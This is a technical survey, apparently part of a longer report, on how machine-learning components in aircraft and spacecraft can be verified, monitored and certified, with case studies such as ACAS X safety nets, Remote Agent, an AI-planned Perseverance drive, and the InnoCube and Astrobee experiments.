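$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are correct, $T$ exceeds 13.8 for about one good image in 1,000. One badly misplaced corner will often push $T$ over that threshold. But if the network mistakenly outlines a parallel taxiway with four neat corners, $T$ will stay low, because the test only detects corners that are inconsistent with each other.

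### Safety nets

For a few functions, engineers can test a network on every input in a finite list and find all its errors on that list. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, one that gives advice on turning and one that gives advice on climbing or descending. The team trained networks to reproduce the original lookup table, ran them on every entry, and stored the correct answer for each entry they got wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the computer checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

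| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Network size | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems fit easily in a modern flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory, while the full table needs at least 4 gigabytes. A better network needs fewer corrections, but even a poor one gives the right answer every time once its corrections are in the table. The team argues that this fully meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation, because no listed situation relies on an estimate.

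The guarantee covers only the listed situations. The computer rounds each real encounter to the nearest one, and the turning system lists 41 bearings, or about one every nine degrees. Rounding a bearing by 4.5 degrees shifts the assumed position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet, which is more than the 500-foot separation that Bak and Tran counted as a collision. The original system interpolated between entries, which reduces this error. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so the system will repeat any poor advice the table contains.

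The simplified turning system fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system, roughly 20,000 times as many as the simplified version. More fundamentally, a safety net requires a complete table of right answers. ACAS X had one before anyone trained a network, but none exists for runway images.

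### Which functions can be monitored

Supporters of run-time assurance know that it won't suit every system. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues cite an earlier report's conclusion that certified backups will not be possible for every application (*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*). Such backups need a conventional algorithm that can reliably judge what the network does.

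The case for monitoring the model in flight holds only if something other than the learned sensor can measure the hazard, there is a safe fallback, and the monitor does not fail at the same time as the model.

A monitor is much less effective if the conditions that cause the network's mistakes also cause the monitor to miss them. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one mistake in a million. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets past the monitor once in a billion hours, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that 1% of the network's mistakes come from low sun that also blinds the monitor's camera. A mistake then gets past the monitor about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

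Adding more networks may not help, because networks trained on similar images can make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components generally, and favours combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For the landing aid, radar or satellite navigation would therefore make a better monitor than a second camera.

Applied to particular functions, the three conditions give quite different answers.

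| Function of the learned component | Independent measure of the hazard | Fallback | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying above a minimum height | Satellite position and a terrain map | Level the wings and climb | Yes |
| Steering on a taxiway | Satellite and inertial position | Slow down or stop | Yes, where stopping is safe |
| Avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position | The broadcasts | Conventional avoidance plan | Yes |
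| Spotting aircraft that broadcast nothing | None, unless the aircraft carries radar | Conventional plan, if something raises the alarm | Not with a camera alone |
| Landing by camera with radio guidance available | The radio guidance | Abandon the approach and climb | Yes |
| Landing by camera with no other guidance | None | Abandon the approach, while fuel lasts | No |
| Turning radio speech into text | Only a person listening | Ask the controller to repeat | Not automatically |
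| Controlling a damaged aircraft | Attitude, speed and load sensors | Conventional controls, which may no longer work | Often not |

NASA's F-15 team could always return to conventional controls because the damage was simulated. If the tail were really jammed, those controls might be unable to fly the aircraft, and disconnecting the network could cause a crash.

Camera-based landing shows why perception is hard to monitor. Airbus tested its vision-based take-off and landing system with safety pilots on board and an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio, as a backup. A monitor works well at airports with that equipment because it can compare the camera's output with the radio guidance. The camera would be most valuable at airports without the equipment, where the monitor has less to compare it with. Satellite navigation can fill much of that gap unless it is jammed.

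An FAA-sponsored project examined run-time assurance alongside other methods between September 2021 and September 2024. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), calls for AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. It concludes that safety-critical use still needs significant advances in assurance and certification. The safety-nets paper came almost two years after the project ended, but its method applies only where a complete table of answers exists, so it does not solve the assurance problem for perception.

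## The case for confining machine learning to less critical functions

Engineers can avoid much of the assurance problem by using machine learning only where a mistake does little harm. Supporters of this approach think the gap between algorithms and verification is smaller than it looks, because the DO-178C objectives that neural networks can't meet mostly apply at the higher software levels.

### Level D, objective by objective

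Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined the existing standards in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* and concluded that a learned system can meet every objective that applies at level D without new rules.

Dmitriev and colleagues assume that the network stops learning before it enters service and that the ordinary software around it follows DO-178C. Their most important assumption is that training happens before the software development that DO-178C covers, which starts when systems engineers hand over their requirements. The systems engineers write down what the network must do, train it, and give the finished network to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. The programmers then only have to code its multiplications and additions. The 2011 supplement on model-based development already describes a similar arrangement,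 in which programmers write code from a model that systems engineers supply.

Thirteen development and verification objectives apply at level D. The table groups them and applies the argument to the hypothetical landing aid.

| Objective at level D | How the developers deal with it |
|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements, and report any that they add along the way to the safety engineers | Write them in words before training |
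| Define the software architecture | Treat the network as one component, because it is a simple sequence of arithmetic |
| Produce the executable program and load it | Do this as for any program |
| Show that high-level requirements comply with system requirements and trace to them | Use the same written requirements for both |
| Check that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Review the text |
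| Test the program against those requirements with normal and abnormal inputs | Run ordinary requirements-based tests |
| Show that the program works on the flight computer | Test it there |
| Show that the tests cover every high-level requirement | Compare the tests with the list |
| Isolate software of different levels from each other | Leave this out, because the analysis covers only level D software |
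| Show that parameter files are correct and complete | Keep the weights out of such files |

DO-178C's other objectives cover planning, configuration control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. These depend little on the technology, so developers can meet them at any software level.

I find the treatment of parameter files the least convincing step. These files change what a program does without changing its executable code, as a navigation database does, and a table of weights fits that description quite well. If a regulator classified the weights as a parameter file, the developers would have to verify all the resulting behaviour, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network. They avoid that verification objective by not using parameter files for weights, which presumably means building the weights into the program, but the network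 would behave the same either way.

The testing objectives may also be easier to meet than they should be. A team can use ten images or ten thousand to test the requirement that a network find the runway from three miles away, and a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The argument therefore shows that a network can comply at level D, but not that it works well. That may be enough for a function whose failure would only slightly increase the crew's workload.

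The FAA is more cautious. It considers existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems in general, so it works out criteria with each company in *issue papers*, which cover the novel features of a particular project.

### The objectives that block level C

From level C upwards, DO-178C also has objectives for low-level requirements, and in this scheme the network itself serves as those requirements. The developers would have to trace its weights to particular functions and show that their tests cover everything the weights specify. Dmitriev and colleagues consider both practically impossible. The developers could achieve structural coverage, but it would show as little as it did for the runway detector.

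Reviewers would also have to confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent. The model-based supplement lets engineers replace some of these reviews by running a model in simulation. Developers could run the network on test images in the same way, provided they also showed that the images were correct and complete. But these tests would not solve the problems with traceability and coverage.

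Building the network into a dedicated chip doesn't help. Under the hardware standard, DO-254, the same two problems arise at higher levels but not at level D.

Later work has also focused on making low-criticality applications easier to approve. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes an "Assurance Profile" for each learned system, similar to a nutrition label on food.

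### Confused terms

Kim Wasson of the air-taxi developer Joby and Robert Voros of Merlin, which is developing automated flight, argued in 2024 that much of the difficulty comes from confused terms. Both joined a 2025 panel of industry and NASA experts, covered by Aerospace America, where Wasson said that autonomy describes how a system should behave, while machine learning is one way to build it. "Autonomy isn't dependent on AI," she said. Natasha Neogi of NASA added that space engineers have built autonomous systems without AI. The panel also rejected the ideas that all AI is non-deterministic and that certifying it would require an entirely new set of assurance methods.

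The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Speaking a Common Language* (2024) also warns that people often conflate automation, autonomy and AI. Whether aviation already uses machine learning depends on the definition. The FAA describes the risk models in ACAS X as "developed through machine learning", but the result is a lookup table, so accepting ACAS X did not require anyone to accept a neural network.

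Clearer terms would keep people from demanding special evidence for every automated aircraft, but they would help less with neural networks. A network with fixed weights is deterministic in the sense that the same image on the same computer gives the same answer. Engineers can therefore repeat a test, but determinism alone does not let them apply the result to other images.

### The FAA's principles

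The FAA wants AI introduced first in low-risk uses and not treated as a person. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", because a copilot carries responsibility and an algorithm can't. If a landing aid misplaces a runway, its designer is responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The FAA also worries that pilots who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail as a person would.

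An autopilot can be highly critical, so this principle alone doesn't confine AI to minor functions. The FAA's plan does so at first, because the agency wants to gain experience where society already accepts more risk, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure would be minor. It would then allow more critical uses over time. It also wants to keep the burden of proof proportionate to the risk, so that the cost of assurance doesn't keep companies from gaining this experience.

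### Approvals granted and pending

Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, not even for entertainment. About a year later, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no regulator had certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

The leading candidate was PilotEye, a traffic detector developed by Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, and Daedalean, the Swiss company that had worked with EASA on landing guidance. It uses cameras and a neural network to detect hazards that other traffic systems can miss, such as gliders, birds and aircraft without transponders, and alerts the pilot. According to Aerospace Testing International, it can detect a Cessna 172 two miles away. If two light aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, that gives the pilot about 26 seconds to find the other aircraft and turn.

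AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Although the product closest to approval only gives advice, it was therefore already above the level at which Dmitriev and colleagues' argument works.

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval to install PilotEye in existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing it at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*. An early roadmap from Daedalean gave 2023 as the certification date. Warwick later reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. The traffic detector that EASA thought it might certify early in 2026 was probably Daedalean's too, but the CAPA report doesn't name it. No approval appears to have been publicly announced by early October 2026, almost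 five years after the application.

Some of the latest delay may have a commercial cause. AIN (2025) reported in August 2025 that the drone maker Destinus had agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million and would give priority to uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) says Daedalean's civil work will continue, but ASDNews (2025) reported that Daedalean's former chief executive would oversee military programmes. Daedalean had already missed its first two dates when Destinus agreed to buy it, so the sale can't explain those delays.

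Another early candidate for EASA approval was a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of the runway. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that it might be approved first, with traffic detection to follow. That system would also advise a pilot.

Merlin has reported more recent progress in New Zealand, where it is testing an automated pilot on a Cessna Caravan. According to AIN (2026), the country's regulator accepted test evidence for two components, and Merlin said it had closed an issue paper on the machine learning that lets the system talk to air traffic control. This suggests that a regulator and a manufacturer can agree on how to handle a learned function before a general standard exists. These steps do not yet amount to approval of the whole system, which Merlin intends to have fly the aircraft from take-off to touchdown.

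### Automated flight without machine learning

A company that wants certification soon can also leave machine learning out. *Reliable Robotics*, a page on the unsigned website Hardware AI Review, says that the company of that name, which is developing automated aircraft, uses rules that engineers can verify under existing standards and does not let a neural network make flight decisions. The page describes this as a deliberate way to get FAA certification sooner, but it doesn't quote the company, so it is weak evidence of the company's reasons.

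Daedalean sold machine learning, yet it conceded much of this point in Mobility Engineering's *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024): "most functions for full autonomy are achievable with legacy technologies". The company wanted neural networks for tasks that usually need a pilot's eyes, such as spotting other aircraft and finding a safe place to land.

### From advice to control

Those tasks are the main difficulty for the low-criticality view. A traffic detector supplements the lookout of a pilot on board, but if there is no pilot on board, it may be the only way to see a glider that broadcasts nothing, and a missed detection could cause a collision. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, names flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses that people don't yet know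 how to certify with confidence.

Daedalean planned to give its systems control of the aircraft in steps. Its roadmap had traffic detection and landing guidance assisting the pilot at level C in 2023. In 2024, the landing guidance would move to level B and land the aircraft itself in an emergency. Aerospace Testing International reported that PilotEye would eventually be connected to an autopilot.

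Years of advisory service might not provide the evidence for such a step. The network's weights would be no easier to trace or review after a million hours in the air. The service record would also be incomplete. Pilots notice false alarms, but if both the detector and the pilot miss a glider, nobody knows about the miss unless the two aircraft collide. Engineers could compare the detector's output with other aircraft's position broadcasts, but that would leave out aircraft that don't broadcast, for which the detector is most useful.

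Pilots may also come to depend on the advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot alone would miss 100 of 1,000 aircraft on a collision course and the detector would miss 50. If their misses are independent, both would miss only five of the same aircraft. But a pilot who stops looking outside until the alarm sounds would miss all 50 that the detector misses. That is still fewer than the pilot would miss without the detector, but ten times as many as safety engineers would have assumed if they relied on the pilot to keep looking.

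The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. That would limit AI to an advisory role, but pilots could still rely on its advice, so designers would still have to test how crews behave after months of mostly correct alerts.

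### The defenders' reply

The FAA says regulators and companies will learn from early projects which assurance methods work. This argument for starting small doesn't depend on advisory hours proving a critical system safe. Daedalean's and Merlin's projects have already forced people to decide what evidence to ask for, and the images and test tools from these projects can be reused even if the failure statistics can't.

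Designers can also keep the learned part of a critical function small. A network could detect the other aircraft while conventional software chooses the turn, checks it against the terrain and limits how hard the aircraft banks. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes a 2025 industry panel at which engineers defended bounded systems of this kind. Limiting the network to detection removes many ways for it to cause harm, but the conventional software cannot avoid an aircraft that the network never detects.

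*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, predicts that manufacturers will certify narrow applications first and then expand. It also predicts that more advanced applications will need breakthroughs in verification, which experience with simpler products may not produce.

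## How space missions check autonomous software

Space agencies have flown autonomous software since the 1990s without waiting for such breakthroughs. They usually check each plan or command before the spacecraft acts on it, rather than showing beforehand that the program will always produce good ones.

### Why space is different

A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth who saw a rock in a rover's path could not stop the rover in time. Autonomy is therefore more useful on a rover than on an airliner, which has pilots on board.

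Engineers can't fully rehearse a mission either. No laboratory can keep a spacecraft weightless for hours or reproduce a Martian crater, so engineers rely on simulators and often discover the simulators' inaccuracies only after launch. Most missions also fly a one-of-a-kind spacecraft, so engineers have no service record from a fleet that could reveal rare faults.

The owner of a robotic mission can take risks, but the price of the spacecraft limits how many. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had a price above $10 billion, and even an ordinary communications satellite runs to hundreds of millions (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). Owners of such spacecraft prefer controllers that engineers can analyse mathematically, even if a large turn then takes tens of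 minutes or hours. For a planned satellite-repair mission, a skilled operator also needs hours or days to prepare and verify one task for the robotic arms.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in 1998 to try out new technology, including an autonomous control program called Remote Agent. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) describe its design in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*. Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with the time for each. They sent Remote Agent goals instead, and three programs on board worked out how to achieve them:

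- The planner turned the goals into a timetable. To take a picture, for example, it might schedule the engine to stop, then the spacecraft to turn, then the camera to start.
- The executive carried out the timetable by issuing commands, with many tasks running at once.
- A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's parts to work out what had failed and how to recover.

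People wrote all the rules and models, so Remote Agent was AI but not machine learning.

The executive was hard to test because its tasks ran in parallel, and some faults appear only when the tasks' steps run in a particular order. Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and each test run tries one of them. A *model checker* is a program that explores every possible order in a simplified model of the software. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report that early in development they translated part of the executive by hand into the language of a model checker called SPIN. Using SPIN, they found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would have missed.

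One kind of error works like this, in simplified form:

1. Task A checks whether task B has posted any news, and finds none.
2. Before A starts waiting, B posts some news and sends a wake-up signal.
3. A isn't waiting yet, so the signal has no effect. A then starts waiting for a signal that has already gone.

If B then waits for a reply from A, neither can continue, which is called a *deadlock*. Programmers prevent this with a lock that keeps B from acting between A's check and the start of A's wait.

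Remote Agent took control of the probe at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. According to SpaceDaily, it ran the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that it had not sent the expected command to shut down the ion engine. The part of the software that issued commands had stopped, although other parts were still running. The probe was in no danger, so the team left the software on while they collected diagnostic data, and halted it from the ground at 4:10 p.m.

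A missing lock in the executive had caused two of its tasks to deadlock. Before the flight, the model checker had found essentially the same mistake elsewhere in the software, but nobody had model-checked the part that failed. Nicola Muscettola, one of Remote Agent's designers, said in the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. The team judged it safe to continue without fixing it. They had Remote Agent generate a new plan and let it fly the probe for six more hours on 21 May, which completed the experiment's objectives.

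Model checking had worked well on the code it covered but did not protect the code next to it. The team could have searched the rest of the executive for the same pattern once they knew about it. JPL later used model checking more widely. *Mars Code* (2014), an article on its Mars rover software, describes using the technique to look for deadlocks and similar timing faults in intricate parts of the software.

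The deadlock also shows a limit of checking outputs. Remote Agent's plan was good, and a reviewer would have approved it. The fault was a missing command, which people noticed only because they knew when the engine should have stopped.

### The Mars drives of December 2025

Engineers can check an output by applying fixed rules, simulating its effects, or having a person review it. JPL used a simulation and human review when a large language model planned two drives for its Perseverance rover on 8 and 10 December 2025.

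People at JPL normally plan a drive by studying images of the terrain and choosing *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. For these two drives, they gave the job to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that can interpret images and text. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* says Claude used the same images and data as the human planners. Tech Briefs lists the inputs as high-resolution pictures from a Mars orbiter and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints.

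JPL ran the resulting commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, before sending them. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers verified more than 500,000 variables this way to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that engineers reviewed and slightly adjusted the commands. The rover also evaluated several possible paths ahead of it as it drove, rather than simply following Claude's route.

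Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day, according to Particle.news, and 246 metres on the second, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars*. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, says in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that the planned path was about 400 metres.

These drives show that a language model can produce a usable route when experts check it. They provide little evidence of how often its routes would be dangerous without those checks. There were only two drives, and a drive counts as a success even if an engineer had to move a waypoint away from soft sand. To measure the model's own reliability, JPL would have to record every correction over many drives and work out what would have happened without it.

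Checking half a million variables also provides less assurance than the number suggests. A compatibility check can catch a command that the rover can't execute or that would turn a wheel too far, but it can't confirm that Claude identified the terrain correctly. If Claude mistook sand for bedrock and the simulation used the same mistaken map, the virtual rover would cross safely. The human reviewers were a more independent check on the terrain because they could look at the images themselves.

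Particle.news reports that the method cut route-planning time roughly in half. This is plausible because checking a proposed route is usually quicker than planning one. But a reviewer who studied every image from scratch would save very little time, and one who only glanced at the route would miss problems.

### What ECSS and NASA ask for

European space agencies and companies write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers guidelines rather than requirements. It starts from the position that existing software standards, which suit deterministic programs, cannot be used to verify machine learning for critical applications.

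ECSS sorts software into four categories, A to D, much as aviation does with its assurance levels. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether something else can compensate for it.

| Worst effect of a failure | Category with no compensation | Category with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
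| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor | D | – |

The compensation can be hardware, an operating procedure or other software. Compensating software takes the category that the original function would have had without it. Suppose a learned program estimates the distance to a docking target, and a collision would be catastrophic. If a conventional program is added to catch its mistakes, the learned program falls to category B, but the conventional one becomes category A. The handbook doesn't cover machine learning in category A, so this is the only way to use it in such a function.

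ECSS recommends treating the learned model as a black box within a larger system. Engineers first do a conventional failure analysis, which covers faults such as a correct value that arrives too late. They then build a *safety cage* of rules and backups that blocks dangerous outputs. For example, if a model controls the pressure in propulsion pipes, a simple rule can reject any command above the pipes' limit. A person can also be part of the cage, perhaps by checking a launch plan that an AI has calculated.

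The cage should consist of conventional parts. ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Two learned models may fail for the same reason, and the second adds new ways for the system to fail.

ECSS considers cages necessary for now, but it expects that methods now in development will let engineers drop them and rely fully on formal verification for safety-critical functions. The results of the 2026 solver competition suggest that this is a long way off for networks that process camera images.

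A binding standard may follow the handbook. A chart of standards from ECSS (2025) lists one on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation, apparently as a new item. The European Space Agency reports that it has also run a project to help extend the handbook by developing a verification process for three uses: spotting anomalies in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth.

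NASA's *Software Engineering Requirements* (2022), known as NPR 7150.2D, sets the rules for the agency's own missions. It grades software by use, with class A for spacecraft that carry people and class B for other spacecraft. Safety-critical software must check its inputs and outputs, confirm that the right conditions hold before it executes a hazardous command, respond to a fault quickly enough to prevent harm, and be able to put the spacecraft into a safe state. These requirements suit a design that wraps a learned component in conventional software. NASA also requires full MC/DC coverage of safety-critical code, which a neural network can achieve with a few tests, as the runway detector did.

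### A learned controller on a small satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by two German universities and launched in January 2025. It turns by speeding up small internal wheels, which makes the satellite rotate in the opposite direction. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe short experiments in which a neural network replaced the satellite's conventional controller. They call the network the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit.

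The team trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards for turning the satellite towards the target and penalties for spinning too fast. To prepare the network for unexpected conditions, they varied the simulated satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% and added sensor noise measured in a vacuum chamber. Once a second, the finished network takes in 39 numbers describing the satellite's state and gives one command to each of three wheels.

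A safety cage of the kind ECSS proposes ran alongside it. The main protection was a cap on wheel speed. For a satellite that starts at rest, the rotation rate $\omega$ that a wheel can cause is

$$\omega = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the wheel's speed and each $I$ is a moment of inertia, which measures resistance to rotation. With the team's figures, the cap of 1,500 revolutions per minute on one wheel limits the satellite to about 12 degrees per second. The satellite is long and thin, so it spins much more easily about its long axis. The cap there was 700, but even that could produce about 24 degrees per second. The cage therefore also watched the rotation itself and switched the controller off above 20. Each experiment could last 15 minutes at most.

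The network first flew on 30 October 2025. The team then retrained it to keep within the cage's limits and compared it with the satellite's default controller in December. They counted a turn as settled once the satellite stayed within one degree of the target on every axis for 15 seconds.

| | Network in simulation | Network in orbit | Default controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly identical turns that settled | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
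| Time to settle | 14 to 38 seconds | 44 to 96 seconds | 66 to 74 seconds |
| Varied turns that settled | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Time to settle | 26 to 96 seconds | 52 to 124 seconds | 78 to 134 seconds |

The network worked despite faults that were not in the simulation. The wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. These faults probably explain part of why the network took almost twice as long to settle in orbit as in simulation.

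The default controller was a weak baseline for comparison. The satellite's main mission needed pointing only to within 17 degrees, so nobody had tuned that controller for precision. The satellite also has no star tracker to check its accuracy independently, so it relied on gyroscopes, which drift.

Thirteen successful turns are good evidence that training in simulation can carry over to orbit, but weak evidence that the controller is reliable. A controller that failed one turn in 20 would still complete 13 in a row about half the time. The safety cage never had to intervene, so the flights didn't test it. Djebko and colleagues want to complement the cage with formal verification.

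The cage was also easy to design because InnoCube can drift safely. Its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles, so the cage could switch the controller off and leave the satellite to drift until an operator reset it.

### A failed docking on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that flies inside the International Space Station using fans. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to replace the part of its software that sets how hard the robot pushes and turns.

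In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe training the network with 10,000 simulated robots at once. They made the task harder in 22 steps, with more distant targets and changes in the robot's mass. In simulation, the network brought the robot within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target about 92% of the time. A network trained without the gradual steps did so less than 10% of the time.

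The team then tested the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator, which runs the robot's real control software, and on an identical robot at a NASA laboratory. That robot floats on a cushion of air above a granite table. It can slide and turn but can't rise, pitch or roll, so the full range of movement had its first physical test in orbit.

In about seven minutes on the station, the robot undocked, turned, moved half a metre and tried to dock. The first docking attempt failed. The robot's error detection found that its position was too far off and automatically switched to the standard controller, which held it still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. During undocking, the network was less accurate than a simulation of the standard controller but completed the move within the allowed errors.

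Chapin and colleagues could not determine why the first docking failed, but they suspect that the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. If so, the safeguard had a weakness, because the standard controller relies on the same estimate. That controller only had to hold the robot still, so a modest error did no harm. A larger error could have disrupted both controllers, and perhaps the error detection as well.

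### When there is time to check

Perseverance could wait while JPL checked its route, because a parked rover is safe. A spacecraft that is landing, docking or reacting to a sudden fault can't wait for people on Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back. In that time, a lander descending at 30 metres per second would fall almost 80 metres, even if people on Earth responded instantly. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, which is often less than a signal from Mars needs to reach Earth.

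An onboard computer can check much faster, but it needs its own knowledge of the world. ECSS gives the example of a learned model that estimates a lunar lander's height to decide when to fire the engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, and firing too late destroys the lander. A rule that the height must be between zero and 100 kilometres would catch only absurd answers. To catch an error of 50 metres, the checker needs a second measurement, such as another laser sensor or a conventional height calculation. ECSS suggests giving the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the surface, where a mistake by the learned model would do the most harm.

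ECSS's docking example has the same structure. A learned model estimates the distance to the target from camera images, and a *Kalman filter*, a standard method that combines predicted motion with measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. This check works if the prediction uses something other than the camera. If the filter's only distance data were the model's earlier estimates, a slowly growing error could shift the expected range too.

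At that point, output checking has become the run-time switching that aircraft designers use, and it needs the same independent measurement and safe fallback. Space missions add experience with slower decisions, where the vehicle can wait safely while people or a detailed simulation examine the whole plan. The closest match in aviation is work done before take-off, such as choosing a route, which a dispatcher could check with conventional performance software. Somebody still has to specify what counts as a bad answer, which is easy for the pressure in a pipe but much harder for ground that only looks solid.

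## Whether the required behaviour can be written down

Proof, testing and monitoring all depend on a statement of correct behaviour. A solver needs a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs, a tester needs the right answer for each test, and a monitor needs a limit. Some of these statements are simple. A rule for the pressure in a pipe, for example, needs only one number. For the landing aid, engineers can easily state that the output should be a runway position within ten metres of the true one, but they can't state which images show a runway or how the pixels determine where it is.

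*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers would have to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Even at 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about $10^{308}$ possible images. A rule such as "a grey strip between white lines that meet near the horizon" would accept many motorways and reject every runway under snow. If engineers did find a reliable rule, they could usually code it directly and would have little reason to train a network.

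### Formulas and examples

For some functions, the requirement is a formula over physical quantities. ACAS Xu is one, which is why researchers could write down properties for it. A simple requirement for two aircraft at the same height is

$$\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2} \;\ge\; 500 \text{ feet}$$

Engineers can check this in any encounter, including ones nobody has recorded. The formula is also independent of the training data, so engineers can use it to find mistakes in that data.

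For runway detection, developers have only example images, labelled by people or instruments. Some runways begin with a stretch of tarmac where aircraft may not touch down. If the labellers mark the start of that stretch as the start of the landing area, the network will learn to do the same, and its mistake will be scored as correct on a test set from the same labellers.

Stating the requirement for the whole aircraft instead can help. An aircraft that taxis by camera must keep its distance $p$ from the centreline below, say, 10 metres, which can be written as a formula. But to prove that it does, engineers still need to know what the camera will show at each position. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) identifies the lack of a mathematical model relating position to camera image as a main obstacle.

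### Writing an operational design domain and covering it

Engineers can describe the conditions in which the camera will take images, even though they can't describe every image. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an operational design domain (ODD) into a *taxonomy*, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an *ontology*, which describes how the parameters depend on each other. For the landing aid, the taxonomy might include the height of the sun and the visibility, and the ontology would record that heavy rain reduces visibility. The ranges are often obvious, but dependencies that come from complicated systems like weather are almost impossible to define in advance.

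Suppose the ODD has six conditions (sun height, visibility, rain, distance, runway width and surface), and engineers divide each into five levels. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. To choose a much smaller set of tests, they can number the levels 0 to 4, pick two numbers $a$ and $b$ from the same range, and set the six conditions to

$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b$$

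keeping only the remainder after division by five. The 25 choices of $a$ and $b$ give 25 tests. Because five is a prime number, the levels of any two conditions determine $a$ and $b$, so every pair of levels appears exactly once.

| Combinations of | Number that exist | Number tried in 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | 375 | 375 |
| Three conditions | 2,500 | 500 |
| All six conditions | 15,625 | 25 |

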